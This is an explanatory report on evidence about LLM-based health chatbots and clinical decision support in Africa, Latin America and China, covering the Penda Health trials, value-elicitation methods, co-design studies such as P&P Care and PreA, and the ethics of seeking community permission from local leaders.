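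Registration is a weak measure of use, since a person could sign up and never call. For most of the time it operated, Babyl was a phone service staffed by people. Babylon announced an AI triage tool for Rwanda only in late 2021, and call-centre nurses used it to help decide what care a caller needed. Babyl's reach suggests that many Rwandans will take medical advice by phone, but it is much weaker evidence that they would take that advice from an AI.

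Babylon collapsed in 2023 after heavy losses in its much larger British and American businesses. Its British arm went into administration that August and was sold, but Babyl closed. Babyl's patients had to go back to seeing a nurse in person at health centres, which had stayed open. The government's agreement had about seven years left to run, but there was no company to carry it out.

No test of the software's accuracy would have predicted this. A ministry signing such a contract should examine the parent company's accounts as well as the product, and insist on keeping a usable copy of the patient records.

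### Penda Health's first two years with an LLM

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult. At first, the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on a patient's notes only when the clinical officer pressed a button.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of them. Some of the errors suggested a lack of local knowledge. GPT-4o treated a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although the reviewers considered it normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general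 condition", as female genital circumcision.

The reviewers judged 7.8% of the responses potentially harmful. Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice but on only 22% of the helpful advice. Clinicians who "followed" harmful advice may simply have been carrying on with their own plans, rather than preferring bad advice. When the researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes.

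Penda then rebuilt the tool. From January 2025 it ran in the background, checked the notes as the clinician finished each part, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge. Penda had considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also added Kenyan guidelines and disease patterns to the tool's instructions and stopped it from recommending tests that its clinics did not offer.

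*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had given the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

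The study also reports how many visits it took to avert one error, which implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters still found a serious fault in about half of the treatment plans. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

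Installing the tool achieved little by itself. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool initially left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but never showed. Penda then picked a respected clinician in each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician with the tool how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

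Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of the care they had received. Of those who received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Training a chatbot to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore teach it to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

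### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or was harmed by something like a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

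Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. These raw rates slightly favour the other group, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) favours the AI, because it is below 1.

The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. At the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If more of the AI group's patients attended clinics where treatment often fails, the group's raw total of failures would be higher even if the AI had no effect. The adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinical officers.

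An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where treatment often fails | 18 of 600 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic where treatment rarely fails | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients attend the worse clinic. Differences between clinicians can have the same effect, since one officer with many patients and an unlucky month could noticeably shift a total of about 100 failures. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the gap, so this account is probable but unconfirmed.

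The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That fairly describes the adjusted odds, but before adjustment the AI group had slightly more failures.

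The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The model costs four cents per patient, so if the estimate of five fewer failures is right, each failure prevented would cost only about $8. The AI group also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covers the cost of the model but may not cover installing and supporting the tool.

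The clinicians' notes did get better. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the AI. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups on several specific tasks, such as using antibiotics correctly and starting treatment for high blood pressure.

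Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Patients never saw the AI's screen and did not know which group they were in. The result suggests that the tool did not make visits worse for patients, but it cannot show how they would feel about an AI that advised them directly.

### What the red alerts imply for removing the clinician

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

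These figures seem to support autonomy strongly. Removing clinicians does harm only if they catch bad advice more often than they spoil good advice. Of the 1,000 alerts, 42 gave bad advice, so even clinicians who caught all 42 would have done more harm than good if they spoiled more than 42 of the others. The panel faulted their choices 716 times. Some clinicians surely had good reasons they did not write down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, but more than nine in ten of the faulted choices would need such a reason for the clinicians to have done more good than harm.

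The alerts are an unusual sample, however, because AI Consult shows red when it finds what looks like a serious mistake. The panel therefore saw the moments when the clinician was most likely to be wrong, and none of the errors that the tool missed. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green. An autonomous system would have to get those visits right too.

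The AI also depended on the clinician for nearly all its information about the patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and recommended that she check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without the AI, but finding it also required someone to take the boy's pulse and listen to his chest.

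People who consult a chatbot alone have to supply the information themselves, and they often do it badly. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did much worse when volunteers described the problem to them. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes research in which people who used LLMs to work through medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own judgement. Many did not know what information to give the LLM. Newer models may close some of this gap by asking better questions, but someone would still need to use a stethoscope to detect a baby's heart murmur.

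The alert review is therefore weak evidence for removing the clinician, though it raises doubts about relying on clinicians to act on good warnings. Penda could start by having a second clinician review each red alert that the first declines. To test autonomy itself, researchers would need to run a trial in which the AI gathers the history and chooses the treatment for one group of patients, and then track those patients' outcomes.

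Such a trial would also need to run outside Nairobi. Penda's patients include many people from informal settlements, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, but its clinics are better equipped than many rural ones, with on-site laboratories and pharmacies, electronic records, and managers who regularly audit clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in places with fewer resources, which is plausible because there may be more mistakes to correct. But advice to order a blood test is useless where there is no laboratory, and clinicians can't use software on a remote server when their internet connection fails.

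The trial cannot show which of these effects would be larger in a village. It excluded people the researchers could not contact afterwards, and only 136 of the 9,347 patients in its main analysis were over 55, so it provides very little evidence about a 62-year-old farmer like Josephine.

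## Finding out what a community wants from the system

A developer who wants to serve Josephine can ask her what she wants, ask people in similar circumstances, or study how her clinic has treated other patients. These are all forms of value elicitation, methods for finding out what people want a system to aim at and what they would give up for it. The table compares six common methods.

| Method | How it works | What it reveals | What it hides |
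|---|---|---|---|
| Value survey | Many people answer the same fixed questions | How common a view is | What people would give up for it |
| Interviews and focus groups | A researcher talks with people alone or in small groups | Reasons, and concerns nobody thought to ask about | How common those concerns are, and anything people are ashamed to say |
| Choice experiment | People choose repeatedly between invented options | How much of one thing people would trade for another | Anything missing from the options, and minority wishes if the analyst only averages |
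| Citizens' jury | A small group of residents hears evidence, questions experts and deliberates for several days | What people think once they know more | The views of quiet members, and the effect of the organiser's choice of experts |
| Co-design | Future users share in decisions about the design | Practical faults and ways to fix them | The needs of people who are not in the room |
| Learning from local records | A developer trains the system on local notes or conversations | What clinicians and patients do now | Whether they approve of it |

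### Surveys and trade-offs

A survey is a fairly cheap way to turn a country's values into training data. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 people in Sri Lanka online about 51 possible values, in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed and used them to produce about 150,000 examples for adjusting language models, which already have values from earlier training.

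The researchers chose a bare majority because a stricter rule might have dropped values that vary between regions, religions and ethnic groups. But their rule still drops a value held by 45% of the country, or by almost everyone in a small minority. Few people who farm two hours from town and read poorly will fill in an online form.

Surveys like this also don't show which value should take priority when two conflict. Most people in a district might endorse both medical privacy and keeping the family informed, but a chatbot with Josephine's biopsy result may have to choose between them. In a choice experiment, people have to choose between options that put such values in conflict.

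In an invented example, 500 people say where they would rather use a health chatbot. They can use a tablet in the village shop, where neighbours may overhear, or a private room at a clinic further away. Each person answers twice, once with the room 20 minutes further away than the shop and once with it 80 minutes further. The analyst assumes that people pick the option with the higher utility, a number for how much they value it:

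U = a × privacy − b × minutes + ε

Privacy is 1 for the private room and 0 for the shop, and minutes is the extra travel time. The coefficient a is the value of privacy, b is the cost of each extra minute, and ε stands for everything the analyst did not measure. The logit model assumes a particular random pattern for ε, which leads to a simple formula for the probability P that someone picks the private room:

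ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b × minutes

Suppose 290 people (58%) pick the room when it is 20 minutes further away, and 90 people (18%) when it is 80 minutes further. The left side of the formula is then 0.32 for the short journey and −1.52 for the long one. It falls by 1.84 over 60 minutes, so b is about 0.031 and a is about 0.94. Dividing a by b shows that privacy is worth about 30 minutes of travel. Analysts use the ratio because the coefficients have no natural unit. If people answer more erratically, a and b both shrink, but the ratio stays about the same.

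Now suppose that 100 of the 500 people have an illness they are hiding from their neighbours, and the analyst splits the sample.

| Group | Pick the room at 20 minutes | Pick the room at 80 minutes | a | b | Travel accepted for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (500) | 290 (58%) | 90 (18%) | 0.94 | 0.031 | 30 minutes |
| Nothing to hide (400) | 200 (50%) | 40 (10%) | 0.73 | 0.037 | 20 minutes |
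| Hiding an illness (100) | 90 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 2.93 | 0.037 | 80 minutes |

The same formula predicts that about two-thirds of the people hiding an illness would travel an hour for a private room, and they need the room most. But a planner who could only provide one an hour away would probably drop the idea after seeing the average, since people seem willing to travel only half an hour.

The analyst can make this split only if the survey asks about hidden illnesses and people answer honestly. Someone who hides an illness from the neighbours may well hide it from an interviewer. If each person made more choices in the survey, the analyst could instead use latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers.

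### What Latin American participants meant by culture

A choice experiment covers only the options its designer thought of, so it helps to let people talk first. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. The researchers mostly kept health and computing professionals apart from other participants, who might not have spoken freely in front of doctors. Participants made up stories about simple drawings, which let them use their own experience without saying it was theirs. The researchers brought in a chatbot only in the second half of the day.

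Researchers were looking for cultural differences that a chatbot might get wrong, and participants talked about money, distance, empty pharmacies, crime and family. People could not afford the journey to a clinic or a day off work. A resident of Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, described wives who live with their in-laws and said the older generation sees no need for women to give birth in a health centre.

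Peters and colleagues conclude that culture in health care cannot be separated from these practical conditions. They imagine a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter for asthma to someone whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The patient would feel that the chatbot knew nothing about how people live there, even though an engineer might call the problem economic or geographic. Distinguishing between facts, health systems and values helps a developer trace an error, but patients may not experience their problems in these categories.

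The workshops also revealed disagreements and complaints that a description of "Latin American values" would miss. A professional in Córdoba, Argentina, said that some patients want to know everything, while others ask only what they should do. Some participants insisted that a chatbot should not diagnose or prescribe. A Lima resident complained that clinics turn away older people who arrive without their children. A designer who mistook this practice for respect for the family might build a chatbot that makes it harder for Josephine to seek care alone.

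All the participants spoke Spanish, although Peru has 48 Indigenous languages, and most of those in the professionals' workshop in Huancayo were medical students. The chatbot they tried ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so people might now set different limits. The workshops are good evidence that these concerns exist, but they don't show how common they are.

### Why stated wishes mislead

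Another professional in Córdoba thought that patients tell the truth to computers more often than to doctors. If so, a chatbot could find out what people want just by asking, but a large HIV-prevention trial in Africa gives reason for doubt.

The VOICE trial gave 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe a daily tablet or vaginal gel, some containing HIV drugs and some a placebo. Earlier studies had suggested that women would be willing to use such products, and community advisory boards had commented on the trial's design. *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) reports that women said they had taken 90% of their doses when interviewed and 88% when answering a private computer questionnaire. The number of unused products they returned implied 86%. But laboratories found the drug in only 25–30% of blood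 samples from women who had received the real drugs. None of the products significantly reduced HIV infections.

The share of doses taken and the share of samples containing the drug are not quite the same measure. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) made a closer comparison. Among women on real tablets who reported taking at least one dose in the past week, 67% had no detectable drug in their blood, whether they had told an interviewer or the computer. The computer spared them an interviewer's reaction, but it still belonged to the people who had given them the tablets, much as a clinic's chatbot would belong to the people treating its patients.

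How researchers asked did make some difference. For *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis*, van der Straten, Stadler and colleagues (2014) spoke to 102 of the trial's participants in Johannesburg through single interviews, focus groups or a series of interviews over a year. Few women admitted to stopping for long, but nearly all knew or had heard of others who did not take the product daily. Some became more open as the interviews went on. One woman, whom the researchers call Thandi, said at first that she sometimes forgot her tablets and took them later, but at her last interview she admitted that she had not taken them for some time.

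The women had understandable reasons for skipping doses. They did not know whether the products worked, they feared side effects, and other people associated the tablets with having HIV. Thandi's husband, who was sometimes violent, opposed her taking them. The women also had good reasons to stay in the trial, which offered free condoms and monthly HIV tests. 91% completed it. A chatbot pilot that comes with free phone data or visits from a nurse may also keep its participants, even if few want the chatbot.

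Reported and measured use are sometimes closer. *A systematic review of adherence to oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* covers a trial in Botswana where people reported taking 94% of their doses, and 80% of those who stayed uninfected had detectable drug in their blood. Use was also high in a trial in Kenya and Uganda among couples in which one partner had HIV, and Marrazzo and colleagues think the partners' support probably helped. A woman can sincerely want a treatment but be unable to take it without such support.

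*Stated product formulation preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among women* (Luecke, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 68 participants after the VOICE trial ended. Interviewers asked the women what they would rather use and also told them what their blood tests had shown. About 81% chose a longer-lasting product, such as an injection, an implant or a vaginal ring. Preferences again differed by country, with 21 of the 22 South African women choosing one of these products but only 12 of the 22 Ugandans. These are still stated preferences, and offering the products would be the real test of whether women would use them.

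Someone planning a health chatbot can ask people what their neighbours would do with it, return for a second and third conversation, and check whether patients follow the advice they say they like. But behaviour can mislead too. If Thandi skipped tablets because she feared her husband, a blood test showing missed doses would not mean she didn't want protection.

### Role-play co-design in P&P Care

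In co-design, the people who will use a system share in decisions about how it works. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, did this for P&P Care, a Chinese chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Community members and researchers swapped roles. Patients acted as designers and chose measures of success, while researchers tried chatbots while pretending to have trouble reading.

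The first phase, "contextual understanding", took place in Beijing in September and October 2024. Twelve patients, eight carers and 16 community health workers tried three existing Chinese health chatbots, alongside eight researchers. Many did not know how to start a conversation, correct the chatbot or steer it. One feared ruining the consultation by giving wrong information. Eight of the 12 patients cared more about living with a disease over the long term than about single symptoms. The team decided to build a chatbot that demanded less of its users, and to add short lessons on how to talk to it.

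In the second phase, "cocreation", community members worked out how patients could best describe their symptoms, and researchers turned this into instructions for the chatbot. The chatbot would ask questions instead of only waiting for them. The community members also shaped the lessons, which became videos of 30 seconds or less. The team dropped the fixed sequence of lessons because 34 of the 36 members wanted to choose their own order.

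In the third phase, "testing and refinement", community members helped write the rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the chatbot's conversations. Two criteria came from their role-play as researchers: whether the conversation lasted as long as the patient expected, and whether it was clear and brief. The team also tested the chatbot on simulated patients who hesitated and described their symptoms vaguely, as people in the workshops had. The chatbot met its targets for everything except patients' awareness of their health needs, and the team took this shortfall as a reason to include the lessons.

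The final phase, "implementation and evolution", began with a pilot of 20 patients in Beijing. Twelve preferred to speak, so the team added live speech recognition. A second pilot followed with 50 patients in ten other provinces. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, where connections were poor, only four in ten patients completed their consultation.

The team made the chatbot shorten its replies on slow connections, store some functions on the phone, wait longer for a response and send text first. After these changes, 98% of consultations reached the end in a simulation of a very bad connection. The completion rate measured in the mountains comes from only ten people, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 74%. Ten people were still enough to expose the fault, which the 36 participants in Beijing could hardly have found, however much say they had over the design.

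### What the P&P Care trial tested

Li and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 11 provinces and analysed data from 2,113 people. Both groups used the same co-designed chatbot, but only one received the lessons first, so the trial tested the lessons and not co-design. Raters who did not know which people had received the lessons used the conversations to score how aware each person was of their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

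Rural participants gained less from the lessons than urban ones, 0.53 points compared with 0.73, although the project was meant for places with few doctors. Connection problems seem to have eased, since under 2% of rural participants dropped out because of them. To find out whether co-design helped, the researchers would have needed a comparison group using a chatbot that engineers built without the community.

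### PreA and the recorded conversations

A team with some of the same members came closer to testing co-design with PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes the specialist a report. The team had planned to train it on recorded conversations from local clinics to teach it how people there talk about their health. A community health worker warned them that "you will just teach it our old problems", according to Springer Nature Communities' *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*.

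Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this warning in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They had refined their chatbot, PreA, with patients, carers, nurses, doctors and community health workers from 11 provinces. They then made a second version by training the co-designed model further on 515 recorded consultations, a step known as data tuning. Both versions interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts scored the resulting reports without knowing which version had written them.

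| | Co-designed model | Same model after data tuning |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking (out of 5) | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis (out of 5) | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests (out of 5) | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The tuned model gave no diagnosis for 90 of the 300 patients (30%) and suggested no tests for 118 (39%) when it should have. It also picked up an unfriendly tone. It had learned from hurried consultations, which averaged about one and a half to four minutes, depending on the province.

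The comparison favoured the co-designed model in some ways. The team had already refined that model on similar simulated patients, using scores from the same expert panel. Where the recordings conflicted with the co-designed instructions, the tuned model tended to follow the recordings, so the experiment partly measured what happens when training overrides good instructions. Sound recordings also leave out much of a consultation. A doctor who silently examines a swollen knee may be doing good work, but a model trained on the transcript learns only that the doctor skipped a question.

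In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) calls the simulation the least rigorous part of the research and treats its result as a hypothesis to test. He thinks the result is evidence against careless training on raw local data, but not against every way of using data. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained on conversations that local clinicians had selected and corrected.

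PreA's randomised trial, like that of P&P Care, did not test co-design. The analysis included 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, some of whom used PreA before their appointment. Specialists spent 3.1 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes with those who had not used it. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA, compared with 3.44 without it. Specialists rated the usefulness of the referral report at 3.69 with PreA, compared with 1.73 without it. Help from staff in using PreA made no clear difference to the results.

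Basu points out that patients knew whether they had used PreA, which may have affected their ratings. Specialists compared a full report with one that gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any report would have seemed useful. He also argues that the chatbot moved work onto patients. They spent about 3.5 minutes with it to save the specialist 1.3 minutes, although this may not have bothered them if they were already waiting. Most importantly, the trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients came to harm.

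### Should AI mirror local practice or reform it?

Tao and colleagues ask whether medical AI should reflect local practice or help reform it. Their simulation is a good reason not to copy local practice wholesale, but it provides little evidence about local values. The judges were mostly doctors, and they scored reports for completeness, appropriateness and clinical relevance. A low score therefore meant that the tuned model fell short of professional standards, which villagers may not share.

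Patients' own answers help show what a community wants. Among people in the P&P Care trial who found the chatbot more useful than their usual care, about 68% valued its initial diagnosis, more than any other feature. If patients at the recorded clinics feel the same way, the local practice of leaving people without a diagnosis goes against local values. But some of the Latin American participants did not want a chatbot to diagnose at all, so a developer can't assume the Chinese answer holds in Peru.

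Some local practice is worth copying. A system can learn the local words for illnesses from recordings, and knowing such words would have helped BRAC's teachers in Bangladesh. What looks like neglect may also be good sense, as when a doctor doesn't order a test because the patient can't pay for it. Developers who change such habits without asking are imposing their own values, which is paternalistic even when they mean well.

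A better use of records is to find patterns and then ask people about them. Suppose a developer notices that doctors in a district often send patients home without naming their illness. A citizens' jury of 16 residents could hear a village doctor, a specialist and several patients explain why, then say whether the chatbot should do the same. Of the six methods, this comes closest to finding out what people endorse on reflection. But the organiser would need to choose the witnesses fairly and let jurors give some answers in private, since a juror with HIV may not want to discuss it in front of neighbours. The verdict would also not show what any one patient wants.

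### Who is left out, and who has no real say

Even careful projects leave people out. The P&P Care trial enrolled only people aged 20 to 80 and excluded those with psychological disorders or conditions that made communication difficult. Its speech system handled more than 200 Chinese dialects but covered some regional ones poorly, which could shut out rural and minority patients who can't type. Peters and colleagues' workshops lasted five hours, which may be too long for people who have crops to plant or a sick parent to care for.

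Small groups can also miss people by chance. If 5% of a district speaks a minority language, a random group of 36 residents has about a 16% chance of including none of them. Real groups are rarely random, because organisers tend to recruit through people they already know.

To check whether a consultation has missed anyone, a project can group the system's future users by language, age, literacy, distance from a clinic and access to a phone, and compare these groups with the people who took part. It should then visit the missing groups, recruit them in numbers above their share of the population, and report their answers separately. A short round of interviews before the project starts, such as a rapid ethical assessment, may reveal groups that the project's list omits.

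People can also attend every meeting without influencing any decisions. Li and colleagues argue that role-play guards against this token participation, but they did not compare it with ordinary meetings. Having a committee is little proof of real participation, since the VOICE trial had advisory boards and most women still did not take the products as planned.

A better check is a public log of what community members asked for, what the team changed, and why it refused the rest. P&P Care would do fairly well, because its voice input, short lessons and part of its rubric can be traced to particular requests. PreA would too, because its team questioned the whole training plan in response to a health worker's objection.

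The log should also record which decisions the team had made before anyone from the community was involved. If the developer has already chosen the model, the diseases it covers and the launch date, participants can change little more than the interface. Peters and colleagues asked about health conversations before they mentioned chatbots, to leave open the possibility that people did not need one. A team can do the same by asking community members, before it spends most of its budget, what would make them reject the system, and by agreeing in writing what it will do if they do.

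## Seeking permission from chiefs, elders and other local authorities

A developer who knows what villagers want from a health chatbot may still need permission to offer it. In many places, a chief, a council of elders, a religious leader or a district official expects to be asked first. Community permission is the agreement of recognised local leaders that a project may approach their people. It does not replace each person's own consent. Medical researchers have sought community permission for decades, so most of the evidence about it comes from research projects rather than health services.

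### Community entry in Ghana

Ghanaian researchers call getting this permission "community entry". *Community-based participatory research in rural African contexts* (2020) describes the steps Appiah followed while running mental health programmes in villages. Outsiders cannot speak directly to a chief, so the team starts with an elder or a member of the chief's council. The elder asks about the project's aim and length, inspects its ethics approval, and tells the team which gifts to bring. In the south these are usually two to four bottles of gin or schnapps, and in the north a calabash of cola nuts.

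The elder passes the information to the chief and his council, who may ask why the team chose their community. The chief replies through a spokesman called a linguist. If the chief agrees, he explains the community's rules, declares the visitors citizens for as long as they stay, and assigns an elder to look after them.

A public meeting may follow the chiefs' approval. *Community engagement and feedback of results in the H3Africa AWI-Gen project* (Agongo, Debpuur and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Navrongo Health Research Centre in northern Ghana prepared for a study of genes, heart disease and diabetes. Its staff met ten paramount chiefs and their elders, who all agreed. They then held about 20 durbars, public gatherings of 50 to 100 people with drumming and dancing, where residents could question the researchers. Next, fieldworkers visited the homes of people picked at random for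 the study. Those who were interested went to a centre where staff showed them the blood tubes, because residents worried about how much blood researchers take. After that, each person went into a private room and decided whether to take part.

The centre picked 2,200 people for the main part of the study, and 2,016 joined. Engagement and recruitment took 13 months, partly because funerals and bad weather postponed meetings. Residents also expected to hear the study's findings. In 2018 the team returned, held six more durbars and gave participants their own results in private.

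The centre had already used this approach for a health service, which is a closer precedent for medical AI than a blood study. In 1994 it consulted chiefs and residents about how to deliver primary care in the district, and they helped design the project. According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, Ghana later built the approach into a national health policy.

Researchers disagree about how public the chief's support should be. If a chief offers to send the town crier to announce a project, Appiah advises the team to decline politely, because residents may take the announcement as an order. He prefers a mediator whom people like but who has no power over them. At Navrongo, chiefs attended the durbars, or public meetings. Such meetings let people hear one another's questions, but also show them that the chief is in favour. A project working in many villages could randomly assign each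 village to one approach, then ask residents in private whether they felt able to refuse.

Skipping the chief is risky too. *Gurus and Griots* (Appiah, 2021) reports that people who live alone often ask whether the chief has agreed before they will consider taking part. It also describes household heads who consult their ancestors before deciding and may then nominate the members they want to take part.

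### The San Code of Research Ethics

The San are Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, numbering about 111,000. Researchers have studied them intensively, partly for their history as hunter-gatherers and partly for their genes. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) sets out what San leaders want from researchers: respect, honesty, fairness and care. Researchers must involve the San from the first idea to publication, get the San Council's approval, explain possible harms in plain language, be open about their funding and keep their promises. They should also leave behind something that improves people's lives. The Council can refuse to work with an institution whose researchers break the code, and in extreme cases it may publish their names in a "black book".

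The code lists the abuses that led to it. Researchers photographed breastfeeding mothers and children in their homes, offered bribes, and broke a promise to show the San a paper before publishing it. Companies sold products based on San knowledge of plants without sharing the benefits. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the code, asked researchers to come in through the door and not the window.

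A genome study published in 2010 was one of the main grievances. Kabata (2024) recounts in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* that the researchers had approval from three universities and Namibia's health ministry, and had filmed four San elders giving verbal consent. San organisations protested that nobody had asked them, and that the paper used demeaning terms such as "Bushmen". The researchers answered that the participants had chosen that term for themselves. But the paper drew conclusions about San people in general, most of whom had never met the researchers, and four elders could hardly consent for them all.

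It is less clear that the San Council could give permission on behalf of San people. Kabata cites research which found that San people in South Africa make their own decisions without consulting the Council. The Council's remit also ends at the South African border. Chennells and Schroeder (2019), in *The San Code of Research Ethics*, a history by a lawyer and an ethicist who worked with the San for years, add that European funders required San organisations to hold elections, which sometimes favoured people who were good at lobbying over more traditional leaders. The funders had therefore helped to determine which leaders later outsiders would ask for permission. Critics writing in The Namibian's *The San people of southern Africa* object that guidelines for research with the San can themselves oppress vulnerable groups, are vague about benefits and are hard to follow in practice.

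### The argument over community permission

Supporters of community permission argue that leaders can protect people from exploitation. A council that has dealt with many projects may spot an empty promise that a single farmer would miss. Leaders can also weigh risks to the whole community. In 1990 the council of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, allowed university researchers to look for a genetic cause of diabetes. Kabata reports that researchers also used the tribe's blood samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Only eight of the 23 resulting publications were about diabetes. Even members who had never given blood were affected, because the tribe considered the inbreeding research demeaning and the migration research conflicted with its own account of its history.

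The council's permission did not prevent this, because the researchers ignored its limits. But the tribe's organised leadership could ban the university's staff from its land and sue. In 2010 the university's governing board paid $700,000 and returned the remaining blood. A health chatbot could create similar risks for a whole community. If its records showed an unusually high rate of HIV in one district, employers elsewhere might avoid everyone from there, including people who had never used the chatbot.

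Critics reply that leaders may themselves exploit people. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* describes a malaria study in rural Malawi, where researchers involved village leaders out of respect for local custom. Some leaders threatened to expel people who did not cooperate or to cut them off from services. One told an interviewer that he kept people off the list for relief goods if they missed his meetings. The research team often did not know about the threats and had little reason to look for them, since it needed high participation and the leaders were delivering it.

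*Balancing Ethics and Culture* (Appiah, Raviola and Weobong, 2024) reviewed 35 papers about individual consent in African research. Of these, 27 argued that individual consent fits poorly with African societies where people make decisions together, and seven said it bypasses community leaders. Only three focused on leaders or men abusing their power. Eighteen recommended seeking agreement from both the community and the individual.

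These are counts of papers, so they don't show how many Africans hold each view. The reviewers searched for papers about problems with individual consent, so they were bound to find many that criticised it. Ten of the 35 were commentaries or personal perspectives, and Appiah had written two of the papers himself. Finding only three papers on abuse doesn't mean that abuse is rare, since people who fear a chief are unlikely to complain about him to researchers who are his guests.

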